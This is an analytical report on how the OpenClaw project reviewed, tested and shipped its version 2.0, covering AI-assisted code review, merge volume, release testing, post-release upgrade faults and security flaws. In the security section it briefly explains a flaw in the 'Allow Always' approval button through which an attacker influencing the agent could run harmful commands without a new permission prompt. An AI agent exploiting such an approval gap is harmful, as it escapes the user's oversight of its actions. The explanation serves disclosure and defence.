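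The March guide also advises maintainers to handle related pull requests together. A maintainer who finds an interesting one should have Codex search for others that attempt the same fix, then merge the best and close the rest. One good merge often settles five or more related issues and pull requests. The queue software described in OpenClaw's *PR Operations* lets a maintainer claim an item for a limited time so that two people don't do the same work.

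When OpenClaw's maintainers dislike part of a change, they often rewrite the code themselves instead of leaving a comment and waiting for the author to revise it, as reviewers do in many projects. The March guide calls these rewrites "normal and expected" and tells maintainers to treat pull requests as descriptions of problems. Lehman told GitHub that OpenClaw was the first project where he had seen this become routine.

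In a February interview, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger — One Person Built a Phenomenon with AI* (2026), Steinberger said most contributors patched the spot where a fault appeared when the real problem was in the program's design. He would ask the model whether it understood what the contributor wanted, then often build a solution from that. Handling a pull request sometimes took him longer than doing the work from scratch.

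Rewriting a contribution avoids several rounds of comments, and OpenClaw tells maintainers to keep the contributor's credit. However, the contributor learns less about the program, and the maintainer becomes partly an author. The March guide forbids maintainers from merging their own non-trivial pull requests without review. That rule might not cover a contribution the maintainer has heavily rewritten, because the pull request is still in the contributor's name.

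### Changes that need a discussion first

By the time version 2.0 came out, contributors had to discuss significant database changes before submitting them. The handbook has a longer list for maintainers, who should talk to colleagues before going ahead with:

- changes to about 30 or more files, or 5,000 or more lines, not counting documentation
- new settings, or changes to setup or to commands in chat services
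- adding or removing a plugin, or changing the outside software that the main program depends on
- security problems, which have a separate channel
- anything the maintainer is unsure about.

Database changes show why some changes need more than a passing test, though they are not on that list. When a user updates OpenClaw, a database change may convert the data already stored on their computer. If the conversion deletes old conversations, going back to the previous version does not restore them, whereas the project can fix a broken menu in the next release. Tests can easily miss the fault because they often start with a small, clean database.

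In May, OpenClaw told reviewers in *AGENTS.MD*, its rules for coding agents, to treat data conversions, changed defaults and stricter checks on settings as risks even if every automatic test passes. Larger changes to behavior or security also needed a review by the person responsible for that part of the program. Ayaan Zaidi, for example, is responsible for the Telegram connection, and Nik Pash of OpenAI for Codex.

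### How much time there was to read

OpenClaw publishes the best evidence of how many people did this work. According to its *Reports And Data*, software in the maintainers' repository compiles GitHub and Discord activity into daily, weekly and monthly reports. Searches did not find reports for July and August, so this section uses three days in May to represent the period when the team built version 2.0.

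| | Monday 11 May | Saturday 23 May | Monday 25 May |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with access | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Active that day | 28 | 16 | 32 |
| Pull requests merged | 146 | 87 | 176 |
| Merged per active person | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

There were fewer reviewers than active people. In *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* for 11 May, at least eight of the 28 active people had written on Discord but done nothing visible on GitHub. Many people on the list also work for other companies, including Microsoft, Tencent, Atlassian and NVIDIA. Sally O'Malley of Red Hat wrote that day that she was busy with another project and planned to return to OpenClaw afterwards. The merges cover all of the organization's roughly 90 repositories.

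During the work on version 2.0, the main repository alone averaged about 330 merges a day. The table below divides them among the May maintainers. Two hours is an assumption about how much of the day a person could spend reading other people's changes, and eight hours is close to the maximum.

| Maintainers reading | Merges per person per day | Minutes per merge at two hours a day | Minutes per merge at eight hours a day |
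|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 45 | 7 | 16 | 65 |
| 32, as on 25 May | 10 | 12 | 47 |
| 16, as on 23 May | 21 | 6 | 23 |

Twelve minutes is plenty of time to review a fix of a few lines. For a change like the CodexBar repair, which added 529 lines, it would mean reading 44 lines a minute, with no time left for the surrounding code. The table also leaves out the duplicates and rejected pull requests that maintainers had to look at.

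The team was growing, according to the release announcement, which would have eased the load. About a third of the changes were also routine maintenance. If those needed no reading at all, the time available for each of the others would rise from 12 minutes to about 18. Even so, people could have read only a minority of the changes closely. They probably skimmed many others or relied on an agent's review.

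The work was also very unevenly spread. The report for 11 May attributes 70 of the 146 merged pull requests to Steinberger. It lists only 77 pull request events for him, so he opened at most seven of the 70 that day; the rest were older or someone else's. Ten hours spent only on these would have given him under nine minutes for each, but the report also lists 387 commits and 203 Discord messages by him. If he had handled the same share of version 2.0's merges, he would have had less than four minutes for each.

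The data on review comments is probably incomplete. *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* for 25 May lists seven review comments against 176 merges, which seems to show that hardly anyone discussed code line by line. But the reports for 11 May and 23 May list no comments of any kind, on days when the review bot was presumably posting them. The count may also be low because maintainers who edit a change themselves have less reason to comment on it.

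### Steinberger on code he has not read

Steinberger has been open about not reading all the code he ships. In January, the podcast host Gergely Orosz introduced him as a developer who claimed to merge 600 commits in a day and no longer read most of the code he shipped, according to a transcript in Versolexis' *The creator of Clawd*. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026) gives the episode's title as "I Ship Code I Don't Read". Steinberger later qualified this in *OpenClaw*, his interview with Lex Fridman, saying he skipped "the boring parts of code".

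In the February interview he said that most code only changes data from one form to another. He watched the agent's output as it appeared and judged whether it was heading in the right direction. He compared this to managing engineers, who will not write everything the way their manager would. He also said he trusted models not to be malicious more than he trusted contributors he had never dealt with.

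These remarks are mostly about code from agents he directed himself, and he made them at least six months before version 2.0. They do not establish how he treated strangers' pull requests in August, but the May numbers fit his remarks well.

The written rule that maintainers must understand a change leaves some room for skipping code, since a person can understand what a change does, and test it, without reading every line. However, the code they skip may be missing a permission check, even if it is dull code that only passes data between functions.

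OpenClaw partly makes up for this with more AI review. Under the May rules, a maintainer's agent had to review its own changes repeatedly before merging, until no valid findings remained. Maintainers could skip this for trivial changes, after an equivalent review by hand, or by choice. Most of the merged code was therefore probably reviewed, though often only by a model.

Anthropic's Claude Code team distinguishes more clearly which changes need human review. Willison reported in July that an AI tool in the team's Slack workspace was landing 65% of its product engineering pull requests, while people still reviewed critical changes by hand. A project as busy as OpenClaw could do the same. The handbook's list of changes that need a conversation would be a good start, although someone would also have to read those changes.

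### Copied pull requests and merge badges

Maintainers with little time look at who sent a change. OpenClaw used to show badges showing how many of a contributor's pull requests had been merged, and the maintainers took a high number as a sign that the contributor could be trusted. Koc told GitHub that people then copied other contributors' pull requests to raise their own counts. He did not report anyone using a faked record to get malicious code merged, but a more trusted name would have made that easier.

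Steinberger described a company that used an automated pull request to promote its product. A mention in a project with hundreds of thousands of followers is valuable advertising, and a company can have an agent request one at almost no cost.

The maintainers had to find duplicate pull requests and work out which one was the original. Pull request numbers show which was opened first, but they don't prove that the later one was copied, because contributors often duplicate each other's work by accident.

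Instead of the badges, the team now gives more weight to transcripts, screenshots, tests and the contributor's own explanation. Contributors must supply these for every pull request, no matter how many they have had merged before. Someone who copies another person's code can also copy the screenshots and description, but may struggle when a maintainer asks why the original author rejected a simpler design.

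A contributor's reputation still affects how pull requests are handled. In March, new maintainers could filter the queue by a "trusted-contributor" label to find better submissions. OpenClaw lists a change in version 2.0 that sends trusted contributors' pull requests to faster test machines. These privileges give people a reason to fake a good record, although neither lets them merge code.

OpenClaw guards the right to merge more carefully. In its contribution guide, it promises to add maintainers "slowly and deliberately" after reading their applications, so it can't quickly clear a backlog by adding more of them. The March guide warns new maintainers that they are now targets for phishing and supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants harmful code in software that others rely on. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could merge such code without a badge or a convincing pull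 request, and the guide strongly recommends a hardware security key.

### Comments on code outside the change

A reviewer sometimes needs to know about code that the pull request does not touch. For example, an agent may write a new function because it did not find the existing one that does the same job. In October, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers point to such code.

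The study covered 92,042 comments that people left on lines of code in agent-written pull requests. The pull requests dated from December 2024 to September 2026 and came from 2,034 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Farrag's software picked out the names of files, functions and other items in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it was before the change. A comment counted if it named an existing item outside the files the pull request changed. To see how often names matched by chance, Farrag also looked them up in unrelated repositories of similar size.

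In one case the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in a file the agent had not touched.

Such comments made up 6.5% of the total (95% interval 5.6% to 7.5%), compared with 1.1% to 1.4% for chance matches. In a checked sample from agent-written pull requests, about 82% of the software's matches were correct, but it found only 59% of the real references, so the true share is probably nearer 9%.

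The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (odds ratio 1.35, interval 1.15 to 1.59). The rise was almost the same for agents' pull requests (odds ratio 1.40) and for pull requests without signs of AI use in the same repositories (1.41), so it was not clearly a problem with agents. Larger projects contain more existing code for a reviewer to mention.

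The rise came mostly between small and mid-sized projects. The odds ratio was 1.67 below 1,500 code files and 0.97 above that, where the interval of 0.67 to 1.41 is too wide to show whether the rise continues or stops. OpenClaw has many plugins as well as phone and desktop apps, so it is very probably in the larger group. Its reviewers may not need more outside knowledge than those of a project half its size, but they still need a good deal of it. Someone who reads only the changed lines in 12 minutes will miss some of these problems.

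At OpenClaw, much of this knowledge may never appear in a comment, because a maintainer who knows the right function can put it into the code. That fixes the pull request, but the next contributor's agent may make the same mistake. Writing the knowledge in an instruction file for agents might prevent this. Farrag compared pull requests with and without such a file and found no clear difference in how these comments rose with project size (ratio 1.04, interval 0.78 to 1.39), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

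OpenClaw does have such a file, AGENTS.MD, with instructions for reviewing agents to check neighboring parts of the program as well as the changed code. If somebody fixes message delivery for one chat service, the reviewer should look for evidence that the others are unaffected or need the same fix. ClawSweeper made this general kind of mistake when it missed the fourth route into ClawHub's private files in its first reviews.

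### Using AI review alongside people

Hauke Mehrtens, a developer of the router software OpenWrt, makes a good case for using both AI and human reviewers. In *AI code review (Claude, maybe Codex)*, Mehrtens (2026) told the project's mailing list in April that replacing human reviewers with AI would not work. The plan was for AI to catch common faults first, such as code that writes past the end of its allotted memory, so that people could concentrate on unusual or complicated ones.

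Much of the time saved comes from avoiding repeat reviews. When Mehrtens finds a fault, the author has to fix it and Mehrtens has to review the pull request again. If a bot finds the fault first, one review may be enough. Having AI scan a component, write the fixes and review them probably cost less than €1 on a subscription, which Mehrtens noted was heavily subsidized. A small model on a laptop took about three minutes to find the bug behind a known security flaw in an old pull request. Mehrtens guessed that AI review would have caught at least half of OpenWrt's past published security flaws, but had not tested this.

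In OpenWrt's setup, the models were poor at finding architectural problems, meaning flaws in how a program divides work and responsibility among its parts. Models have improved since April, so this weakness may be smaller now. The weakness matters particularly for OpenClaw because Steinberger's main complaint about contributions was that they fixed a symptom and left the design problem in place. A bot can correctly find no bug in such a change and still recommend the wrong solution.

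OpenClaw has turned some of its architectural decisions into rules that an agent can check. For example, the main program must not treat any particular plugin specially, and plugins may reach the main program only through approved interfaces. ClawSweeper can check every pull request against these rules, while a tired maintainer might miss some. The rules help less when a contribution raises a question the maintainers haven't settled, such as whether two plugins that duplicate each other's work should share a new part of the main program. An agent can lay out the options, but someone who will maintain the result needs time to choose between them.

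## Testing and shipping the release

OpenClaw released a new version about every two days until July 2026. It then went 48 days without a release, if the 230 days in Rudolph's announcement are counted from the first commit, which Willison dates to 25 November 2025.

In the announcement on OpenClaw's site, Rudolph attributed the gap to growth. The team was getting bigger, and the volume and pace of work had outgrown both the code's foundation and the release process. The team rebuilt both together, then took extra time to make sure version 2.0 worked for new users and people upgrading.

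### Why the releases stopped

OpenClaw had kept much of its data in separate text files. As part of the new foundation, version 2.0 moved more of it into SQLite, a database that runs inside the program. This change is hard to ship in stages because each intermediate version could leave users' data in a slightly different layout, and the team would then have to test upgrades from all of them.

The release tools also had problems. OpenClaw lists 19 maintainer fixes in version 2.0 with titles that begin "fix(release)". One (#132029) deals with a full verification that failed as the comparison with the main code grew. Another (#131714) keeps release checks from hitting rate limits, the caps online services put on requests.

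Stricter testing rules probably mattered less. In May, OpenClaw skipped its longest tests by default, even for stable releases. By June, it required them for every stable release. But the project kept releasing new versions under that rule, so it can't explain a seven-week gap.

OpenClaw's maintenance list includes preparing a fourth beta of version 2.0 and changelog entries for iPhone app versions 2026.7.23 and 2026.8.10.

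### Testing each change

To keep up with 330 merges a day, OpenClaw splits its tests across many machines, a practice called sharding. The result is ready only when the last machine finishes. An hour of tests split equally across six machines takes ten minutes, but if one machine gets 25 minutes of tests, the whole run takes 25 minutes.

During the work on version 2.0, OpenClaw began dividing the browser app's tests by measured duration instead of file size, because a short file may start a browser and run for minutes. It also rebalanced other tests to reduce what it called "five-minute stragglers".

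The maintainer change list shows several ways testing went wrong at this volume. Its titles usually name a fault but not its cause.

Two pull requests can each pass their tests and still break the main code once both are merged. For example, one might rename a function while the other, tested against the older code, calls it by its old name. Developers call this merge skew, and one commit in OpenClaw's list (8f3b2ab) repairs the code's formatting after a case of it. Merge skew can also affect more important code, such as a permission check.

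At 330 merges a day, about seven other changes enter the main version during a 30-minute test run. OpenClaw's merge command guards against new code on the contributor's branch but not against these changes. A project can close this gap by queuing pull requests and testing each one on top of those ahead of it, though merging then takes longer.

Tests can also interfere with each other. Developers often replace part of a program with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed results, so that they can test another part quickly. If several test files share a process, a mock left behind by one file can make tests in the next fail even though the code works or, worse, pass without running the real code. OpenClaw fixed this problem in its startup tests (#103582) and in the browser app's tests (#111554).

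According to OpenClaw's notes for a June beta, the project had already separated much of its tests' data that month, so the problem evidently comes back as people add tests. Rebalancing can expose it again, because moving a test file to another machine changes which tests run before it. OpenClaw has a command that lists tests which alter shared settings, but the command doesn't block anything.

A check that passes when it should fail is hard to notice. OpenClaw generates a file that defines the messages its programs exchange, along with matching code for its Apple and Android apps. The protocol:check command is supposed to catch mismatches, but until #133090 it passed even when the published definitions were outdated. An app that relied on those definitions could send a message the Gateway didn't understand.

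That fix came in the last 1% of pull request numbers, so the checker may have been unreliable for much of the release. Another change (#129830) rejects one type of test result unless there is evidence that the test ran. A simple way to find such faults is to break something on purpose and confirm that the checker reports a failure.

A contributor or an agent also accidentally cut short the code for the browser app's sidebar, and a later commit (b5273e7) restored it. Code that stops in the middle of a line usually won't build, but if a whole block disappears, the program may still build and pass every test that doesn't cover the missing part. A simple automatic warning would help, for example when a small fix removes hundreds of lines from one file.

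### Temporary test machines

Crabbox, which also supplies the rented machines for cloud sessions, lets an agent test its work in the middle of a task, before committing it, instead of waiting for the tests on the pull request. According to Crabbox's website, it leases a machine, copies over the working files with any uncommitted edits, runs the tests and sends back the output. It then releases the machine or keeps it ready for another run. The machine can run Linux, macOS or Windows, so a developer with a Mac can check a Windows bug using the same files.

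A small program on the developer's computer copies the files and starts the command. According to Crabbox's operating guide, a team can also run a coordinator, which holds the cloud account's credentials, tracks leases and cleans up afterwards. The coordinator can refuse a lease that would exceed a spending limit. Leases also expire, which matters when agents rent the machines, because they may leave some running.

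OpenClaw tells its agents not to move large test runs onto the laptop, where several agents would compete for the same processor and memory. Crabbox tests uncommitted files, and if those files change after the test, nobody can tell exactly which version passed. That is acceptable while an agent is still working, but a release needs results for a saved commit.

### Recording a fault before and after the fix

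Some faults, such as a reply that arrives without its attachment, appear only in the running program. Mantis, the tool that ClawSweeper suggested for the CodexBar fix, can record them. According to OpenClaw's *Mantis*, the tool builds one version known to have the fault and one with the fix, runs the same scenario on both, and saves the evidence. A separate program can then post the screenshots and video on the pull request.

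One scenario tests the reactions that OpenClaw adds to a Discord message to show its progress. The old version only gets as far as "queued", while the repaired one should reach "thinking" and then "done". The comparison passes only if the old version fails and the repaired one works, because if both worked, the scenario would not have reproduced the fault and would be no evidence for the fix. A crashed test machine doesn't count as reproducing the fault either.

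In November, this before-and-after command had only two scenarios, both for Discord. Other Mantis checks covered Slack and the browser app's chat, and Telegram had a separate tool. Mantis did not support WhatsApp or Matrix. OpenClaw had added Telegram recording to Mantis in a May beta, but Mantis probably recorded only a small share of the pull requests in version 2.0.

OpenClaw warns that a successful Mantis recording is not enough on its own to permit a merge, so reviewers still have to check which version ran and what happened. Still, the project came to rely more on visual evidence during the work on 2.0. One entry in its maintenance list (24435f5) requires live testing and "inspected visual proof" before anyone merges a change that users will see.

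### Freezing a release candidate

The main code changes about 14 times an hour, so the team runs its release tests on a fixed copy, called a release candidate. In June, OpenClaw told maintainers to create a release branch, set the new version number, refresh the generated files and run a first round of checks before going further.

An agent could do much of this. Under the June instructions, a maintainer could let it make up to four attempts at a beta, after which it had to stop and report. After each beta, someone had to search the main code once for critical fixes and copy over only the important, low-risk ones. Searching only once is sensible because, at this pace, there is always another fix to wait for.

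OpenClaw also changed its rules about test code. In July, it took the tests from a separate trusted version so that new tests could check an older release. By October, it required new release candidates to use the tests from their own commit. Maintainers need new results if they change the program or its tests, but they can repair the publishing tools without starting again. This makes it clearer what passed, although an older branch gets a new test only if somebody copies it over.

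In May, OpenClaw told maintainers to create a release branch only when the main code was passing its tests. By October, failures in the main code no longer delayed a release, though the release candidate still had to pass its own tests. With hundreds of merges a day, waiting until everything in the main code worked could take a long time.

### Testing installs, upgrades and live services

OpenClaw builds the package once and gives the same file to each group of release tests, according to its *Full Release Validation*. Tests that run in the source folder can pass even when a file is missing from the package, and rebuilding the package for each test could produce slightly different copies.

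By October, a full test covered nine combinations of installing and upgrading on Linux, Windows and macOS. One upgrade test starts with a published version that contains an existing user's data, then has that version update itself while the Gateway is running. This matters because the old version's updater starts the process, and the team can't repair an updater already on people's computers.

The upgrade tests needed repairs during work on version 2.0. OpenClaw lists one change that restored the beta upgrade test (#120680) and another that gave slow data conversions more time to finish (#120700). These repairs fit Rudolph's explanation that the team spent extra time on upgrades, but OpenClaw hasn't published how many days that took.

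Other tests use real chat services, because a mock can't show that Telegram has changed how it handles messages. The Telegram tool reserves a test account for one test at a time, since two tests sharing an account could read each other's messages. A late fix (#131893) makes WhatsApp tests keep their account until the Gateway has stopped.

The October tests also check whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's services can reuse text from earlier requests. If this stopped working, users might notice only a higher bill.

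### Deciding whether a failed test matters

In October, OpenClaw required the person in charge of a release to classify every failed test as a blocker, which stops the release, or a flake, which fails at random. Maintainers can rerun a flake at most twice on the same commit. They must keep the original failure on record and open an issue or pull request to repair the test. OpenClaw does not rerun failed tests automatically.

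Some reruns are necessary. If a release has 300 tests and each one fails at random 1% of the time, all 300 will pass on the first attempt in only about 5% of releases. But reruns can hide a real fault. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Limiting reruns helps, but someone still has to examine the first failure carefully.

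The rule was still changing during the work on version 2.0. One commit added retries for flaky tests on virtual machines (9275f47), and another limited retries (1f591bb).

### Publishing the package

After the tests, the release tools publish the plugins on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages, and then publish the main program. Phone and desktop apps may come later. OpenClaw never replaces a version that is already public, so even a tiny correction gets a new version number.

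Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) includes the test record for a November release, 2026.11.3. The record gives the exact commit, links to the runs that tested and published the release, and a hash of the package that users can check their own download against. One Telegram test is marked only "not supplied", and OpenClaw does not count a skipped test as a pass.

Under the October policy, known malware stops a release, but known security holes in outside libraries don't. OpenClaw records the holes, fixes them in the main code and ships the fixes later. This avoids delaying releases for holes that may not affect OpenClaw, but it is a risky default for a program with so much access to its owner's computer. Organizations with stricter rules should read the dependency report before installing.

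The project is more cautious about new versions of those libraries. During the work on 2.0, OpenClaw waited seven days before adopting them (#129941), which gave other people time to discover a malicious version.

### One large release or many small ones

The table compares version 2.0 with the average release before it. It assumes that merges arrived at a steady rate and, for illustration, that one pull request in 1,000 contains a fault that gets past the tests.

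| | Average earlier release | Version 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests | about 150 | over 16,000 |
| Average wait between merge and release | about 1 day | 24 days |
| Faults that reach users together | 0.15 | 16 |
| Tests needed to find one faulty change | up to 8 | about 14 |

The last row is lower than one might expect because developers don't have to check every change. They test the version halfway between the last good release and the bad one to find out which half contains the fault, then repeat the process with that half. A release with 100 times as many changes needs only about seven more tests.

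In practice the search is harder. Merge skew can leave some intermediate versions unable to run. If the fault appears only during an upgrade, each test also needs a fresh copy of the old data. When 16 faults arrive on the same day, they can produce overlapping bug reports, so the team first has to work out which symptoms come from the same fault.

A long gap between stable releases makes most sense for the database and other connected changes, because the team can test one upgrade thoroughly instead of dozens of partial ones, and users convert their data only once. It makes much less sense for small, unrelated fixes. A user whose bug was fixed in mid-July had to wait until 30 August for a stable release or use a test version with thousands of other changes.

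A project can avoid some of this by preparing the large release on one branch and publishing small fixes from another. OpenClaw now has a maintenance line for people who prefer an older version. On 10 November it published both 2026.9.37, which Releasebot lists with 28 pull requests, and 2026.11.3, which had 34. Maintainers have to adapt and test some fixes twice, which gets harder once the two versions store data differently.

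## How the release performed after it shipped

OpenClaw's team expected people to upgrade to version 2.0 with little trouble. In the announcement, OpenClaw said it did not want to give existing users "an update that broke what they already had". Koc said, "We waited till the experience on this was out of this world."

Some users upgraded smoothly, but InfoQ reported that others had failed migrations, Gateways that would not start, missing automations or errors when signing in to their models. It gave no numbers for either group. Accurate numbers would be hard to get because OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so the team may hear of a failed upgrade only if somebody reports it.

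Before version 2.0, users complained through July that the Gateway failed to start after updates, according to TechSpot. On 30 June, OpenClaw (2026) had opened the notes for v2026.6.11 with "We heard the feedback", followed by fixes for stuck messages, reconnections and model setup. For version 2.0, OpenClaw listed more than 150 fixes to installing and updating. It also warned that upgrading from version 2026.7.1 with the package manager pnpm 11 still required a manual repair.

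The riskiest change was moving saved conversations into the SQLite database, which makes it hard to go back to an older version. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised users to make a backup first.

TechSpot mainly criticized the release's timing. It expected the new version to be considerably nicer to use, but thought most people had moved on to agents inside apps they already paid for. The top commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, asked who was still using OpenClaw. That is weak evidence about the quality of the code, but users with good alternatives may leave after a failed upgrade without reporting it.

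### Three faults from report to repair

OpenClaw's notes for the next few versions have no dates, but issue and pull request numbers give a rough idea of timing. People opened about 650 issues and pull requests a day during the work on 2.0 and about 880 a day from then until early November, so a gap of 100 numbers represents three or four hours.

**Unfinished session migrations.** An update could show a success message before it had finished converting the user's old conversations, and the new Gateway then would not start. Somebody opened a fix (#134228) within about an hour of the report (#134206), judging by the gap of only 22 between their numbers. OpenClaw shipped the fix in v2026.8.2, but it only made the update stop with a clear error.

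Some of the underlying causes took longer to fix. In v2026.9.1, OpenClaw fixed a fault that blocked the conversion when an old conversation contained identical events (#134568). Version 2026.8.2 had also added a repair for databases with an older layout (#134208), but that repair did not undo all its changes if OpenClaw rejected the conversion. A contributor opened a correction (#134272) a couple of hours after the original, but it was not included in v2026.8.2.

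A reviewer reading the code would probably not guess that a user's history contained identical events. Upgrade tests on copies of real, old data could have found the problem. A simpler test that sends the Gateway a message after each update would have exposed the false success, whatever its cause.

Some valid cron jobs, which OpenClaw uses to run automations at set times, disappeared during the upgrade. Somebody may have filed the bug report (#133347) while the team was still finishing the release, since its number is only 39 above the highest-numbered pull request in the main list of maintainer changes in 2.0. A fix (#133858) followed within a day and shipped in v2026.8.2.

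Until v2026.9.1, a related fault meant that one malformed old job could stop the valid jobs and the Gateway from starting. OpenClaw now sets such a job aside and records the reason (#134704). An upgrade test could have caught both faults by including one broken job in the old data and counting the valid jobs before and after the upgrade.

Doctor, OpenClaw's built-in repair program, takes a lease on a database to stop other programs from changing the data at the same time. After converting a user's sessions, Doctor restarted the Gateway without releasing its leases, which left the Gateway blocked. In version 2026.8.2, Doctor releases its leases before restarting the Gateway (#134429).

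This fault may not have been in 2.0. Version 2026.8.2 also changed how Doctor works with a running Gateway (#134031), and #134429 may correct a mistake in that change. Of the three faults, this one was the easiest to catch in review, because a reviewer could have asked which program held the lease during the restart. Separate tests of Doctor and the Gateway could both pass without catching it.

### What the next four releases repaired

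The table separates probable fixes to 2.0 from new features and fixes for older faults. The times run from the newest pull request in 2.0 to the newest in each version, so users received each version somewhat later than shown. The last two rows draw on OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* and *v2026.9.3*.

| Version | Approximate days after 2.0 | Probable repairs to 2.0 | Older faults | New features |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
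| v2026.8.2 | 2 | Session migrations, lost scheduled jobs | Voice replies (#90364) | Linux desktop app, four themes |
| v2026.9.1 | 4–5 | Lost credentials, silent chat plugins | Empty data folders from old versions (#114678) | Diagrams in chat |
| v2026.9.2 | 6–9 | Settings written to the wrong location (#138822) | Incomplete workspace files (#127505) | Rearrangeable task panels |
| v2026.9.3 | 9–13 | Browser tabs stranded by an update (#140484) | Project files changing owner in Docker (#140993) | Public links to conversations |

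Some of these assignments are uncertain. Issues numbered well below 133,000 are older than 2.0, but a newer report may describe an old fault that nobody had noticed.

The login errors probably came from the way 2.0 moved stored credentials. Version 2026.9.1 added a way to restore them after an interrupted move (#134952). A second fix (#135346), opened about half a day later, was for moves that OpenClaw had recorded as complete even though credentials were missing.

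The plugin fault seems to have affected more people. After an update, older plugins for Telegram, WhatsApp, Matrix and Feishu could stop passing on incoming messages for a reply. OpenClaw thanks ten accounts for the fix (#135179), compared with one to three for most other fixes. Testing the new Gateway with plugins from the previous release would probably have revealed the problem.

The section on updates and maintenance in v2026.9.1 lists 52 bug fixes, of which 19 mention migrations or legacy data. The 52 fixes make up about 4% of the changes in that release. The team kept adding features while it fixed upgrade problems, so anyone who needed a fix also had to accept hundreds of unrelated changes.

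At least one later repair was a good candidate for 2.0, given the complaints in July. Version 2026.8.2 can restart a Gateway that a failed update left stopped, apparently thanks to pull request #119516, which a contributor opened about three weeks before the last ones in 2.0.

Two problems remained after the first repairs. In v2026.9.2, OpenClaw said that a report about a Discord upgrade (#138342) was still unresolved. Version 2026.9.3 began requiring newer builds of Node, the software that runs OpenClaw, because older ones could cut off text stored in SQLite (#140672). The text loss may have been the most serious fault, since a user would notice a Gateway that doesn't start but could easily overlook a shortened message. OpenClaw does not say whether anyone lost text.

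### Security flaws

The security site vuln.today lists 695 CVEs, or publicly catalogued security flaws, for OpenClaw and its related products. That is a very large number for a program less than a year old, partly because the program has so much access and so many people were looking for flaws.

The site lists 47 high or critical flaws published between 22 and 30 September. Most did not affect 2.0:

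- Version 2.0 fixed 24 of them.
- July versions of OpenClaw and its Windows companion fixed another 19.
- Two were in ClawHub.
- Two were in the iPhone app.

One flaw that 2.0 fixed was in the "Allow Always" button. When a user on a Mac or Linux computer approved one exact command, OpenClaw allowed the program in that command to run with any instructions. An attacker who could influence the agent might then use the program for something harmful without triggering a new approval prompt (CVE-2026-100560).

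Most of these entries appeared about four weeks after 2.0 came out, which gave users time to upgrade before the details were public. But users who had delayed upgrading for fear of a failed migration were still exposed. A separate security update for the previous version would have protected them without requiring them to migrate.

Two flaws in the iPhone app affected versions before 2026.8.11, including 2026.8.10, which the team had prepared during the work on 2.0. The more serious flaw (CVE-2026-100551) was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Two screens in the app did not check the Gateway's saved certificate fingerprint, so an attacker who could redirect the connection could steal the password. The attacker would also need another certificate that the phone trusted, which makes a widespread attack unlikely. The other flaw (CVE-2026-95815) wrote reusable access keys to the phone's diagnostic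 log.

Version 2.0 also used a vulnerable version of Sharp, an optional image library. OpenClaw updated Sharp in v2026.8.2 but warned that a memory plugin could still install the vulnerable version. In v2026.9.1, OpenClaw removed Sharp where the program did not need it (#134923).

Some risks come from deliberate choices. TechSpot noted that sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach on the computer, was still off by default in 2.0. In v2026.9.2, OpenClaw warned that its default settings let agents with the relevant tools read other agents' conversations, including other users' conversations. It told people who do not trust each other to run separate Gateways.

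### The record to November

OpenClaw went back to frequent releases after 2.0. Releasebot lists version 2026.11.2 on 9 November, then 2026.11.3 and a test version of 2026.11.5 the next day. The new release process still had problems. OpenClaw called 2026.11.2 incomplete because it had postponed publishing some plugins and skipped the Android app, which was still numbered 2026.8.2 in its version file. Releasebot also lists ten changes to the publishing tools between 8 and 11 November.

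Ordinary repairs took much longer than urgent ones. The median pull request in 2026.11.3 was roughly three weeks old when the version came out, and its number was about 16,000 behind the latest. The oldest, #125646, dates from about mid-August and reached users of the main version about 12 weeks later. It stops an empty setting from erasing the saved certificate that OpenClaw uses to recognize another machine.

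The number of open issues would help show whether the backlog grew. GitHub displays the current total, but a project needs to record it regularly to see a trend. New issues and pull requests arrived about a third faster after 2.0 than during the work on it, so the team had to resolve more of them each day to keep the backlog from growing.

### How many newcomers came back

OpenClaw's totals do not show how many of the 569 first-time contributors to 2.0 returned. At most 49% could have come back for v2026.9.1, which had 281 credited contributors. The true share must be lower because those 281 include maintainers and other regulars.

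At least 23 of the 64 accounts credited in 2026.11.2 also appear in the credits for one or more of the first four releases after 2.0. Several of the 23 belong to maintainers, including Koc, Rudolph and Steinberger, so this is not a retention rate for newcomers.

Credits can also make someone look more active than they were. OpenClaw credited @kip-claw for a sidebar fix (#140125) in version 2026.9.3. If this is the Kip that runs on a Raspberry Pi, OpenClaw had not yet merged any of its code, and the credit was probably for reporting the fault.

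A better count would start with people whose first merged pull request was in 2.0 and check whether they had another merged within 90 days. That period ended on 28 November, so anyone can now do this from the public history. Ideally, the count would separate people who reported or fixed a second problem of their own from accounts that sent pull requests in bulk.

### Measuring whether review kept up

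**Faults per merged change** measures how often faults got past review. Of the 52 update and maintenance fixes in v2026.9.1, 46 have pull request numbers above the highest in the main list for 2.0. If each fixed a separate fault in 2.0, the rate would be 2.6 faults per 1,000 changes, based on the 17,675 changes OpenClaw analyzed. The real rate could be higher, because this count covers only one area of one later release, or lower, because some of the faults were older than 2.0 and some needed more than one fix.

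Git can show which earlier change last altered each faulty line. OpenClaw could use this to compare faults in changes that a person read closely with faults in changes that only an AI reviewed. The project would need to record how each change was reviewed, since a merge does not show whether anybody read the code. It could also compare faults in maintainers' changes with faults in outsiders' changes.

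**The share of changes reverted** is easier to measure, because searching the code history for reverts since 30 August would give a minimum. But this measure could make OpenClaw look better than it is, because the team often corrects a faulty change by adding another, as it did with the old database layout, and these corrections do not count as reverts.

Time to repair should be measured from the first report until a working version reaches users. Contributors opened the first fixes for the session and scheduling faults within a day, and the first repair release followed soon after. By contrast, the median in November was three weeks, though that counts only from when the pull request was opened. These figures are estimates that exact dates from GitHub would replace.

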